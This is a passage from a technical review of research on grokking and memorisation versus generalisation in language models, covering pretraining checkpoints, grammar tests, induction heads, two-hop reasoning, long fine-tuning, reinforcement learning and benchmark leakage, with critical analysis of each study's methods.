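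Finding such hidden changes requires following separate groups of data. Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) did this in *Grokking in Pretraining?*, using ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE from step 5,000 to step 1.1 million. They describe the result as the first evidence of grokking in the pretraining of a practical language model. A first version of the paper appeared as Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*.

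They drew 10,000 samples of OLMoE's training text for each of four domains: mathematics, code, commonsense knowledge and organic chemistry. A sample counts as memorised from step t* if, at every later checkpoint t,

loss(t) ≤ ε and |loss(t) − loss(final)| ≤ δ.

The loss has to be low and stay close to its final value. The researchers set δ to 0.05 and chose ε separately for each domain, so that 20–25% of the samples met the criterion before the last checkpoint.

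To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint, because a model fresh from pretraining follows instructions poorly. They then gave it benchmark questions. A question counts as generalised from the checkpoint after which the model gets it wrong at most once.

Li and colleagues found no global grokking, in which a model memorises most of its training data at about the same time and later starts answering most test questions correctly at about the same time. Samples met the loss criterion at many different times. Benchmark accuracy began to rise steadily only after many samples had met it, and this took more memorised samples in mathematics and code than in the other two domains.

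For a closer view, the researchers grouped the training samples by the step at which they counted as memorised, and the test questions by the step at which their answers settled. A matching algorithm then paired the groups one to one by the similarity of their wording. The four pairs they show from mathematics all have a delay:

| Training text counts as memorised from step | Matched questions settle from step | Delay in steps |
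|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

In local grokking, each group of data has its own late rise in accuracy, and groups that take longer to fit also take longer to generalise.

### Had the model memorised the text?

Low loss is the weakest of the usual measures of memorisation, and the thresholds here are generous. In a robustness check on the chemistry text, Li and colleagues varied the threshold, ε, from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of 22% for each true token, and a loss of 2.0 to 14%. Ghosh and colleagues used a threshold of 0.2 in their experiment, which corresponds to a probability of 82%. Even at a loss of 1.5, the chance of reproducing a 50-token passage by sampling from the model is less than one in 10³².

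The capacity estimate supports the same conclusion. A model that can store perhaps a thousandth of its training text cannot have stored the quarter that meets the criterion, so most of those samples must be easy to predict.

Most of them were probably also new to the model at the time. If OLMoE made one pass over its data in random order during the 1.1 million steps, then it had trained on only about 0.5% of the samples by step 5,000, when the first group in the table starts to count as memorised. For the other three groups, the share trained on by the equivalent step is roughly 11%, 22% and 34%. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that low loss on text the model has not yet trained on comes from combining what it has already learned, and that earlier studies might have called this generalisation.

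By the definition used here, it *is* generalisation. The delays in the table are therefore gaps between two kinds of success on new material, predicting mathematical web text and answering mathematical questions. Success at answering questions comes later, which is interesting but not surprising, because a model can predict much of a worked solution from its style and notation without being able to produce one.

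### Is the late jump real?

Some of the jump comes from how the researchers formed the test groups. Suppose that thousands of questions settle at scattered moments, so that average accuracy climbs gradually. Anyone who picks out the questions that settled at step 490,000 and plots their accuracy will still get a steep rise at that step, because they selected the questions by when they settled.

There is a similar reason to doubt the delay. Li and colleagues concentrate on training groups that met the criterion early, since these leave more checkpoints to study, and most of the test groups that could be paired with an early group met it later. Pairing the four training groups at random with ten test groups, one per checkpoint, would make all four delays positive about one time in four. The delays also lengthen from left to right, which is less likely to be chance, but this pattern is based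 on four pairs from one domain.

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) also object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the pattern comes from pretraining alone. For mathematics, the fine-tuning set, MetaMathQA, contains rewritten questions from the training part of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and the test questions come from a dataset built on the same part. The researchers removed the 10% of test items that looked most like pretraining data, but this doesn't address overlap with the fine-tuning data. Every checkpoint received the same fine-tuning, so the differences between checkpoints must still come from pretraining, but they might reflect how readily each checkpoint learns from fine-tuning rather than what it could already do.

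### Two measures of routing

Li and colleagues also looked for a change inside the model that would track generalisation while the loss stays flat. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them. The experts chosen are a record of how the model processed a text.

For each text, the researchers rank the experts in each layer by their average router weight over all tokens. They keep experts from the top of each ranking until these account for 70% of the weight. The text's *pathway* lists the kept experts layer by layer, such as 3,1,5-9,1 for a model with two layers. The *pathway distance* between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one pathway into the other. For example, the distance between 3,1,5-9,1 and 3,2,5-9,1 is 1.

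The other measure follows a single text from layer to layer. Every expert has a vector in the router's weights, and the weighted average of these vectors describes where layer l sends the text. Call this average e_l. *Pathway consistency* compares neighbouring layers by the cosine of the angle between their averages, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way. The printed definition is

C = 1 − average over l of [cos(e_l, e_(l+1)) ÷ largest such cosine for this text].

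With cosines of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the ratios are 1, 0.75 and 0.5, their average is 0.75, and C is 0.25. If all three cosines were 0.8, C would be 0.

Early in training, most texts followed nearly the same pathway through the model. The pathways then diverged, and those of texts that had met the loss criterion later moved closer together again. The changes were small, with the average distance between pathways across all domains staying roughly between 525 and 555. This distance shrank most in the early layers and grew in the last layer.

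Across checkpoints, both measures correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy. Each cell in this table gives the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, followed by the Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order.

| Domain | Pathway distance | Pathway consistency | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.95, −0.95 | 0.92, 0.95 | −0.04, −0.21 | 0.48, −0.11 |
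| Code | −0.93, −0.93 | 0.98, 0.99 | −0.07, −0.21 | 0.55, 0.87 |
| Commonsense | −0.98, −0.97 | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.64, 0.41 | −0.58, −0.46 |
| Chemistry | −0.93, −0.95 | 0.99, 0.95 | 0.79, 0.95 | −0.33, −0.32 |

Under the printed formula, the consistency column contradicts the paper's conclusion. A higher C means more erratic routing, as the example shows and the paper itself states, so the positive correlations would mean that routing became more erratic as accuracy improved. Most likely the researchers reversed the sign before computing the correlations, or left out the "1 −". The labels of the two measures also seem to be swapped in the plots, because the values for "distance" lie near 0.3 and those for "consistency" between 680 and 690. These may be presentation errors, but anyone who wants to use the measure first has to work out the correct sign.

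### Four to six checkpoints

The correlations rest on few data points, which makes them less impressive than they look. The study had ten checkpoints, but the correlations use only those from after accuracy began its sustained rise. A caption in the first version of Li and colleagues' paper refers to "five checkpoints".

The Spearman values allow a check, because a handful of points can produce only certain numbers. If n checkpoints are in perfect order except that two of them tie in accuracy, the correlation is

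√(1 − 6/(n³ − n)).

To four decimals, this gives 0.9487 for four checkpoints, the value printed for mathematics and chemistry; 0.9747 for five, the value printed for commonsense; and 0.9856 for six, the value printed for code. (Five checkpoints with two ties would also give 0.9487.) In the code column, the values for the two losses, −0.2052 and 0.8721, fit five checkpoints but not six, so the comparison between routing and loss in that domain may use different sets of checkpoints.

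With four points and one tie, a random order would match the accuracy order this well, in the expected direction, one time in twelve. The larger weakness is that checkpoints are not independent draws. Any two quantities that change steadily over the same period will correlate. If accuracy rose throughout the selected checkpoints, the number of training steps would have a rank correlation with it as high as any routing measure, even though step count does not measure generalisation. In chemistry, training loss has the same rank correlation with accuracy, 0.9487, but the sign is wrong for a measure of progress.

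The choice of checkpoints also excludes the period when a warning would be most useful. While accuracy is still flat, a developer wants to know whether it will rise, but the correlations start only once it is already rising.

Li and colleagues tried to rule out a general drift. The distance between mathematical texts and code fluctuated without a downward trend, so the convergence happened within domains. How evenly the router spread its weight explained only about 6% of the variation in pathway distance. They also trained a much smaller mixture-of-experts model, nanoMoE, with 55 million parameters, on about 25 billion tokens. Its routing measures correlated with accuracy on four commonsense benchmarks without any fine-tuning, which answers the objection about fine-tuning. But all the Spearman values for nanoMoE are multiples of 0.1. Five checkpoints can produce such values, but ten without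 ties cannot, so these correlations again seem to rest on about five points.

A theorem about a model with one layer gives some reason to expect a link. It bounds the model's error on new data by a sum that includes

σ² × (effective dimension) ÷ n,

where σ² is the noise in the labels, n is the number of examples, and the effective dimension is roughly the number of independent patterns that the model's routing lets it fit. Simpler routing lowers this number and so tightens the bound. The proof assumes that the router is fixed and that the experts barely move from their starting weights. It therefore compares different fixed routers and doesn't describe a router that reorganises during training, which is what the researchers claim to have observed in OLMoE.

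Pathways within a domain probably do converge during OLMoE's training. The study did not test whether developers could use this convergence to detect a model stuck at memorising, because it included no model that failed to generalise.

### A test with seen and unseen phrases

Muckatira and colleagues reconstructed the missing comparison between seen and unseen cases using BLiMP, a test of English grammar made of sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is correct and the other has a small error, as in "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

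In each pair, the researchers marked the shortest run of words that contains the error and the context needed to judge it, here "this sketch" and "this sketches". If they found either phrase word for word in the training text, they put the pair in the exposed group, and otherwise in the unexposed group. An unexposed pair is new only in its wording, since the training text contains many other phrases that follow the same rule.

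They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text for 2,000 steps, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. At the capacity per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated, the 60-million-parameter model would have about one bit of capacity per token, about 200 times as much as OLMoE, so it had much more room to store phrases.

The lag is the number of steps between the moment the exposed group first reaches 80% accuracy and the moment the unexposed group does. To be measurable at all, it needs a grammar set that is neither too easy nor too hard. Of BLiMP's 67 sets, the researchers dropped 19 that the models mastered almost at once and 27 on which they never reached 80%. After further filters, such as a minimum of 100 exposed pairs, six remained. They trained the 60-million-parameter model three times with different seeds:

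| Grammar set | Lag in steps, three runs | Runs with a significant lag |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, set 1 | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, set 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 1 | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 2 | 300, 900, not measurable | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
| "There is" with raising verbs | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

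For each run, the researchers tested whether the lag was significant by randomly dividing the same pairs into groups of the original sizes 1,000 times and measuring the lag each time. They counted the lag between the original groups as significant if fewer than 5% of the random splits produced one at least as long. The paired groups from OLMoE lack this kind of control.

Muckatira and colleagues kept the five sets with significant lags for their main analysis and dropped the second determiner set because it showed no significant lag, so "five of six" is a fairer summary than "across five grammatical phenomena". The dropped set tests nearly the same rule as the first determiner set, which makes it harder to attribute the lag to the grammar.

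The models' attention changed over the same period. A transformer uses attention to draw information from earlier tokens, and each layer has several attention heads that do this separately. In the first determiner set, one head's attention from the noun back to its determiner rose by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. In other grammar sets, the largest increases were in other heads, mostly in later layers. The models also got better at predicting the correct unexposed phrases, and most of that improvement happened during the lag.

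### Could common words explain the lag?

Phrases that occur in 200 million tokens are likely to consist of more common words than phrases that don't. Models learn common words earlier, so the exposed group might lead because its words are familiar, whether or not the model stored any phrases. The random-split test can't exclude this, because a random split mixes common and rare words in both groups. The test shows that the exposed pairs differ from the rest in some way that matters, but not that exposure to the phrase causes the lead.

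The results for the first subject–verb set make this explanation plausible. The unexposed group reached 80% at step 600 in the median run, and it lagged the exposed group by 300, 400 and 500 steps across the runs. So in at least one run, the exposed group had reached 80% by step 200. The training loss was still about 6.8 at that point, which means a typical probability of 0.1% for the true token, so the model had learned little more than which words are common. Accuracy over the whole set was only 51% to 54%. If this average holds for that run, the model got fewer than 40% of the unexposed pairs right, which is worse than guessing.

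A preference for common words would produce this pattern. The plain form of an English verb is usually more common than the form with -s, so a model that always favours the more common form gets "the students perform" right and "Paula references Robert" wrong. A phrase like "Paula references" is also unlikely to occur in the training text. The first determiner set shows a similar early bias, with an overall accuracy of 21% at step 100 and 17% at step 200.

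The definition of exposure adds to the doubt. It covers the whole 2,000-step window, so a pair counts as exposed even if its phrase first appears at step 1,900, long after the group has passed 80%. It also counts the ungrammatical phrase, which provides no evidence for the correct sentence. Muckatira and colleagues cite Ruzzetti and colleagues' finding that word frequency has little effect on grammar tests in fully trained models, but the lag occurs in the first few hundred steps, when frequency should matter most.

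A better control would match the two groups for word frequency. Better still, researchers could delete chosen phrases at random from the training text and train again, as in the counterfactual measure of memorisation. Without such a test, the lag is delayed generalisation in the broad sense. It is hardly grokking, since it lasts only a few hundred steps and the curves climb gradually. In the grokking runs on division, the delay was a hundred times as long as the time needed to fit the training set.

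### Jumps that come from the metric

An 80% threshold makes a gradual improvement look like a single moment, and other sudden gains may also be products of measurement. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent jumps come from how researchers score answers. They compared small and large models, but the argument applies equally to checkpoints from a single training run.

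Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the score rises from 0.6% to 11%, and when p reaches 0.95, the score reaches 60%. The all-or-nothing score makes the model's steady improvement look sudden. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored such tasks with measures that give partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth.

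Some sudden improvements remain when performance is scored continuously. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pretraining loss. On some benchmarks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and only then improved, even with continuous scores. The original grokking result also holds under a continuous measure, since the addition network's loss on unseen sums dropped suddenly too.

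Muckatira and colleagues checked their result by computing the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. In the first determiner set, the average difference was −2.34 at step 200, +0.23 at step 500 and +3.12 at step 2,000. The improvement is therefore real, but it looks steady rather than sudden. The objection applies more strongly to the OLMoE study, because it sorts questions by a yes-or-no rule about when their answers settle.

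### Copying heads

The best-documented abrupt change in pretraining passes this test. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) studies attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If an unfamiliar name such as "Zorvath Quell" occurs once in a text and "Zorvath" appears again later, such a head attends to what followed the first "Zorvath" and makes "Quell" more probable. The mechanism needs two layers. A head in an earlier layer adds information to each token about the token before it, and the *induction head* in a later layer uses this information to locate what followed the earlier occurrence. Because the mechanism works for names that were not in the training data, it is a rule rather than a stored answer.

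The researchers measured how much earlier text helps a model by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this benefit grew abruptly early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a small visible bump. Models with one layer, which can't form induction heads, showed no such change. In small models, switching off the heads removed much of the benefit of earlier text. For larger models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened at the same time.

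Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, argue that learning to copy from earlier text is a form of grokking. They pretrained a model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. Its loss fell quickly at first, but its ability to copy lagged and then rose abruptly. The number of tokens trained on did not affect how fast copying developed, and induction heads formed in shallow layers before deep ones. Penalties and other forms of regularisation, which speed up grokking in small networks, made copying develop sooner or better.

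This does resemble grokking, but without the initial stage of memorisation. The addition network answered its training sums correctly from memory before it found the rule. A language model without induction heads lacks the copying skill for familiar and new names alike, and later acquires it. Lv and colleagues use the fast-falling loss as the sign that the model has fitted its training data, but that loss covers everything the model is learning, most of which has nothing to do with copying.

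Changes this quick are also easy to miss. OLMoE had already trained on about 20 billion tokens by the first of the ten checkpoints, at step 5,000, and it trained on roughly 500 billion more before the next one.

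## Does it occur when a pretrained model is trained further?

Fine-tuning comes much closer than pretraining to the conditions under which small networks grok. A developer often has only a few hundred or a few thousand examples and trains on them for many epochs, so the model can fit them all and then carry on training. The developer can also easily hold back similar examples as a test. Large models have ample capacity to memorise training sets of this size. For example, 400 worked solutions of at most 10,000 tokens each contain at most 4 million tokens. At the rate that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than 6,000 bits per token.

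The small networks started from random weights and had to develop every feature they used, whereas a pretrained model already has many. If the delay in grokking is the time a network takes to develop new features, as in the lazy-to-rich account, a pretrained model may show little delay. The clearest grokking on anything like factual knowledge comes from networks trained from scratch. The few long fine-tuning runs on pretrained models have not produced a late jump.

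### Chaining two facts

Suppose a model has learned that Ana's mother is Bella and that Bella was born in Cairo. To complete "Ana's mother was born in", it has to find Bella, the *bridge*, and then look up her birthplace. This two-hop reasoning is easy if the model can write down "Bella" first, but here it must answer at once, so both lookups have to happen inside the network.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built an artificial world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts about each, or 40,000 facts in all. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on all the facts and on many two-hop chains built from 95% of them. The remaining 5%, the isolated facts, appeared in training only on their own.

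With 7.2 training chains for every non-isolated fact, the network fitted its training data in about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on unseen chains of these facts never exceeded 9.2%. It approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps, which is grokking in the full sense. On chains of isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

To find out why, the researchers read the network's intermediate activity as if it were the final output, and swapped parts of that activity between questions to see which swaps changed the answer. In the grokked network, the lower layers looked up the bridge and the upper layers looked up the fact about it. The bridge was already present in the middle of the network when the network had fitted the training data, and the upper layers' lookup developed during the training that followed.

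This arrangement requires the network to store a fact such as "Bella was born in Cairo" twice, in the lower layers to answer the direct question and in the upper layers to complete a chain. If the fact never completes a chain in training, nothing pushes the network to store the upper copy, so when completing a chain it can find Bella but fail to find Cairo.

The same count of stored items explains the speed of grokking. At 7.2 chains per fact, a network that memorises everything stores 8.2 items for each fact, while one that uses the rule stores at most two. More chains per fact widen this gap, and at 18 the network reached 96.7% on unseen chains before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed did not change the relative delay.

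Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against a critical dataset size, but the efficiency argument behind that idea still holds. Unlike in modular addition, a model that uses the rule here must store new facts for every new entity. Both solutions therefore become less efficient as entities are added, and only the ratio of chains to facts changes which is more efficient.

The network did better at comparisons, such as whether one person is older than another. It can look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. After a long delay, it also answered comparisons between entities whose facts had been isolated in training.

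### Real questions, mostly invented facts

In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) studied the task using 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of questions that combine facts from Wikipedia. The collection has only about one chained question for every two facts. An eight-layer transformer trained on the original comparison questions fitted them perfectly, but its accuracy on new ones did not improve late in training.

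The researchers then used a language model to write more facts and questions. For the comparison task, they went from 120 facts and 60 questions to 1,000 facts and 8,000 questions. Some of the added facts were false, but this didn't harm the reasoning because the network could still learn how the facts fit together.

| Question type | Unseen questions, facts used in training questions | Unseen questions, isolated facts |
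|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 100% | 96% |
| Two-hop chain | 93% | 7% |

The pattern closely matches the one in the artificial world. The model generalises to isolated facts when comparing but not when chaining, even though the added data raised the ratio for chains to 6.25. The headline accuracy of 95–100% therefore applies to comparisons, which typically ask whether two places are in the same country. An ungrokked network scored 59% on the isolated facts, not far above the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. The gains on isolated facts were modest when full Wikipedia paragraphs replaced the short statements.

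The term "real-world" also needs qualifying, because the language model generated at least 88% of the facts in the comparison set and over 99% of the questions. Abramov and colleagues report the best of three runs. They too trained from scratch, and they left pretrained models to future work.

### Is the wait worth its cost?

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether grokking gives a network a better way of reasoning, which might justify long training. They used the same kind of artificial world and a transformer that shares weights between its layers, so that both lookups can draw on the same stored facts. Such a network doesn't need a second copy of the facts, and it can eventually chain isolated facts too.

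The model fitted its training data in about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000, it began to find the right bridge for chains of isolated facts, but it didn't use the bridge reliably until about a million steps. For chains of ordinary facts, it followed the same internal path before and after grokking. He and colleagues conclude that the path was present early and that the long further training connected the isolated facts to it, rather than creating a new way of reasoning.

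More training data could replace the wait. The researchers added training chains that combined each formerly isolated fact with ordinary facts, once as the first step and once as the second. By 300,000 steps, every correct answer on the test chains went through the bridge. The test had become easier because those facts were no longer isolated, so the comparison isn't quite even. Still, developers have little reason to wait if they can produce enough chains, though they may have to otherwise.

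Another variant shows that accuracy curves can mislead. When the added chains used the isolated facts only as the second step, accuracy still rose late, as in grokking, but the model did not reach its answers through a correct bridge. The researchers call this fake grokking.

They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,000 new facts, together with old facts and old chains. The properly grokked network could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a chain. If the new fact came second, the network found the bridge but failed to complete the chain. The fake-grokked network memorised the new facts but could not chain them with old ones. So even real grokking gave the network a rule that worked for the facts it had trained on at length but only partly for new ones. The researchers tested one artificial task and one unusual design, and they warn that the results may not extend to ordinary transformers,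 whose layers have separate weights.

### Hundreds of epochs on a pretrained model

*PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes fine-tuning a 12-billion-parameter model for 200 epochs to see whether prolonged training would produce grokking. The checkpoints from epochs 100 and 200 performed only modestly on the paper's benchmarks. One run can't exclude grokking, especially since the model was trained on a varied set of instructions with no single rule to find.

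*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers more systematic evidence. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models on long worked solutions and tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Every run had 51,200 training steps, so runs with more epochs used fewer examples. They measured memorisation as the share of training tokens for which the model's top prediction was right.

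| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B: training tokens right | Olmo3-7B: test score | Qwen3-4B: training tokens right | Qwen3-4B: test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 96.1% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100% | 38.8% | 100% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 100% | 38.4% | 100% | 12.4% |

The test scores rose while the models were memorising, rather than afterwards as in grokking. Olmo's score then levelled off, and Qwen's fell. Memorising and generalising evidently happened together for most of the training, and Kopiczko and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

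Part of the explanation is that Olmo finished only 24% of its answers within the length limit after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished answer scores nothing. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones. These results suggest that repetition taught the model to carry a long solution through to the end, which also helps on new problems, and that the particular answers mattered little.

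The experiment does not rule out a later jump. The models fitted the data by about epoch 32, so 128 epochs is roughly four times as long as fitting took, compared with 50 times for two-hop chains. The longest runs also had the fewest examples, which may explain why Qwen's score fell.

How much repetition helps varies a lot between settings. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that loss on held-out data worsened after about two epochs and that further training did not improve task scores. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), models tolerated up to 64 repetitions. Held-out loss can also get much worse while accuracy stays above 70%, which *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calls over-memorisation.

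### A sudden jump in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has produced a jump that looks far more like the famous grokking curve. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a collection of programming problems generated from templates. One group of problems comes from Manufactoria, an old computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tapes they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for it, so the solutions could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. In a typical problem, the program must accept every robot whose tape contains green, green, red, blue, blue in that order.

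Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, because it relies on differences in reward among 16 attempts at the same problem, and there are no differences if all 16 fail.

The researchers therefore began by rewarding a program for each test case it passed. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, with hardly any program passing every test. They then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs did so. The success rate then rose sharply, and the trained model solved essentially all of the 100 test problems.

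Simple arithmetic explains much of this curve's shape. Each training step covered 48 problems. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1.6%, so on average fewer than one of the 48 problems provides any signal. Once one attempt in ten succeeds, about 39 do. Each success makes the next more likely, so learning accelerates sharply after a long period of almost no progress.

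The model failed on its *training* problems throughout the flat period, so it had not memorised solutions before it generalised. Sun and colleagues call their result grokking, although they describe the original phenomenon of that name as memorisation followed by late generalisation. Their result is better described as sudden learning after a long search, and in this respect it resembles the abrupt appearance of copying heads in pretraining.

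What the model learned generalised, within limits. In another part of DELTA, the model wrote programs to simulate balls bouncing inside moving containers. Its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. After training, it solved 50–75% of somewhat harder problems but only a few per cent of the hardest. It solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features it had trained on separately, such as a rotating container and a moving one. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a new idea, such as recognising a perfectly periodic path.

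The jump doesn't always happen either. On a harder group of Manufactoria puzzles, partial credit never led to a complete solution. Practice on related puzzles about matching colour patterns could prepare the model for the target problems in place of partial credit, but practice on equally difficult puzzles about reading colours as numbers did not.

### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

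*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), a much-cited paper, suggests that the training method determines whether a model memorises or generalises. It compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. In the paper's card game, the model must combine four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, so a jack, a queen and two twos give 10 + 10 + 2 + 2. In the test, the prompt changes their values to 11, 12 and 13, so the same hand needs 11 + 12 + 2 ÷ 2.

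The researchers also used a street navigation task. In training, the model answered with compass directions such as "northeast", and in the test it had to use relative ones such as "slightly right". All the scores below are for the changed rules. They measure complete solutions in the card game and single steps in navigation.

| Task | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
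|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

All four rows show the same direction, but "memorises" is a strong word for it. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, whereas these scores measure failure when the problem changes. A model that still counts kings as 10 may be able to solve new hands under the old rule. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is so large that the model was probably still answering in compass directions. It had lost an ability, which is a different failure from never learning a rule. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) applies this distinction to the whole debate, noting that many comparisons test whether old abilities survive, not whether the model gains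 new ones. It also points out that Chu and colleagues did not train on long worked reasoning.

Fixed prompts appear to be a large part of the problem. If every training prompt states the same rule, a model can do well in training without using it. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) varied the prompts in the same card game and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. When the training data included both varied prompts and worked reasoning, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning, both on changed instructions and on harder problems.

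The two methods often get unequal amounts of data too, because in reinforcement learning a model generates many attempts at each problem and learns from them. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave supervised fine-tuning as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had used, and its generalisation improved greatly. When they matched the total number of attempts, the two methods generalised equally well. When the solutions also came from a careful mix of sources, supervised fine-tuning generalised better than reinforcement learning.

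The dispute continues. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which concerns models that also process images, accepts that there is a gap and tries to close it by filtering the fine-tuning data. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects results on both sides, and reports that some apparent gains over the usual sequence of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning came from bugs in a training framework. Still, the label "SFT memorises" looks too broad, since changing only the data can reverse the result. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed some supervised fine-tuning first to stabilise the model's output format.

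### When better scores come from leaked answers

Reinforcement learning can also raise a score by bringing out memorised answers. Wu and colleagues explained the gains from random rewards on MATH-500 this way. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of a Qwen2.5-Math model trained with such spurious rewards, which can be random or even favour wrong answers.

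Comparing scores on leaked and clean tests can separate the two explanations. If training has improved the model's reasoning, its scores should rise both on leaked questions, which were in the pretraining data, and on clean ones, which were written later. If training has only made stored answers easier to retrieve, scores should rise only on the leaked questions. DELTA uses an invented language to provide a clean test. For Qwen2.5-Math, the researchers used MATH-500 and MinervaMath as leaked sets and LiveMathBench as the clean one.

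Scores rose sharply on the leaked sets but only slightly on LiveMathBench, the clean one. The small gain came from the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so it probably reflects better formatting of answers. As training with incorrect rewards went on, the model became more confident of the correct answers to MATH-500 questions but worse at predicting the full text. It did not become more confident of the correct answers on LiveMathBench.

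A clean set is not enough to show leakage, because newer questions may be harder. Llama and OLMo serve as controls, since they showed no sign of having memorised the questions. The same kind of training made them *less* confident of the MATH-500 answers, which makes leakage a much better explanation than the difficulty of the tests. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, showed the same signs of leakage as Qwen2.5-Math.

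The evidence from inside the model is less clear. Yan and colleagues restored parts of layers 18 to 20 to their weights from before reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on a group of MATH-500 questions and from 88% to 72% on a similar MinervaMath group, but stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench questions. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Yet the original model scored 78% on the MATH-500 group, so it could already answer most of those questions at least some of the time. Selecting questions by one failure and one later success exaggerates the change from training.

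A final test used a detector that reads the activity in layer 19 and weakens 50 neurons there when it identifies a likely leaked question. It flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had newly got right, and none of the 130 questions from LiveMathBench and AIME 2025, a recent maths competition. Of the 128 MATH-500 answers, 19 became wrong. The other 109 stayed correct, so the model either stores them partly elsewhere or produces them by some means other than recall.

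## Can losses and answers during training show that a model is stuck memorising?

During fine-tuning, the training loss falls whether the model is storing the solutions or learning how to find them. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, trained Llama3 8B on the same school maths problems at several learning rates, which control how far the weights move at each step. Several runs ended with nearly perfect accuracy on the training problems, but their accuracy on new problems varied widely.

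A held-out test distinguishes such runs only at the time of the test, because a flat score can jump late in training, as in the addition network, or stay flat for good. The score also doesn't show which training examples the model has merely stored, and it is misleading if the test questions have leaked into the training data. A smooth total loss can also hide sudden gains in single skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues found this by splitting the loss by type of sample, according to Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*.

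### Accuracy before memorisation

In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must give the total, 72. A model that has stored the reference solution will write it out word for word, whereas one that can work out the answer may reach 72 in different words. Kang and colleagues use this difference to measure how well a model did on each training question before it began to reproduce the reference solution.

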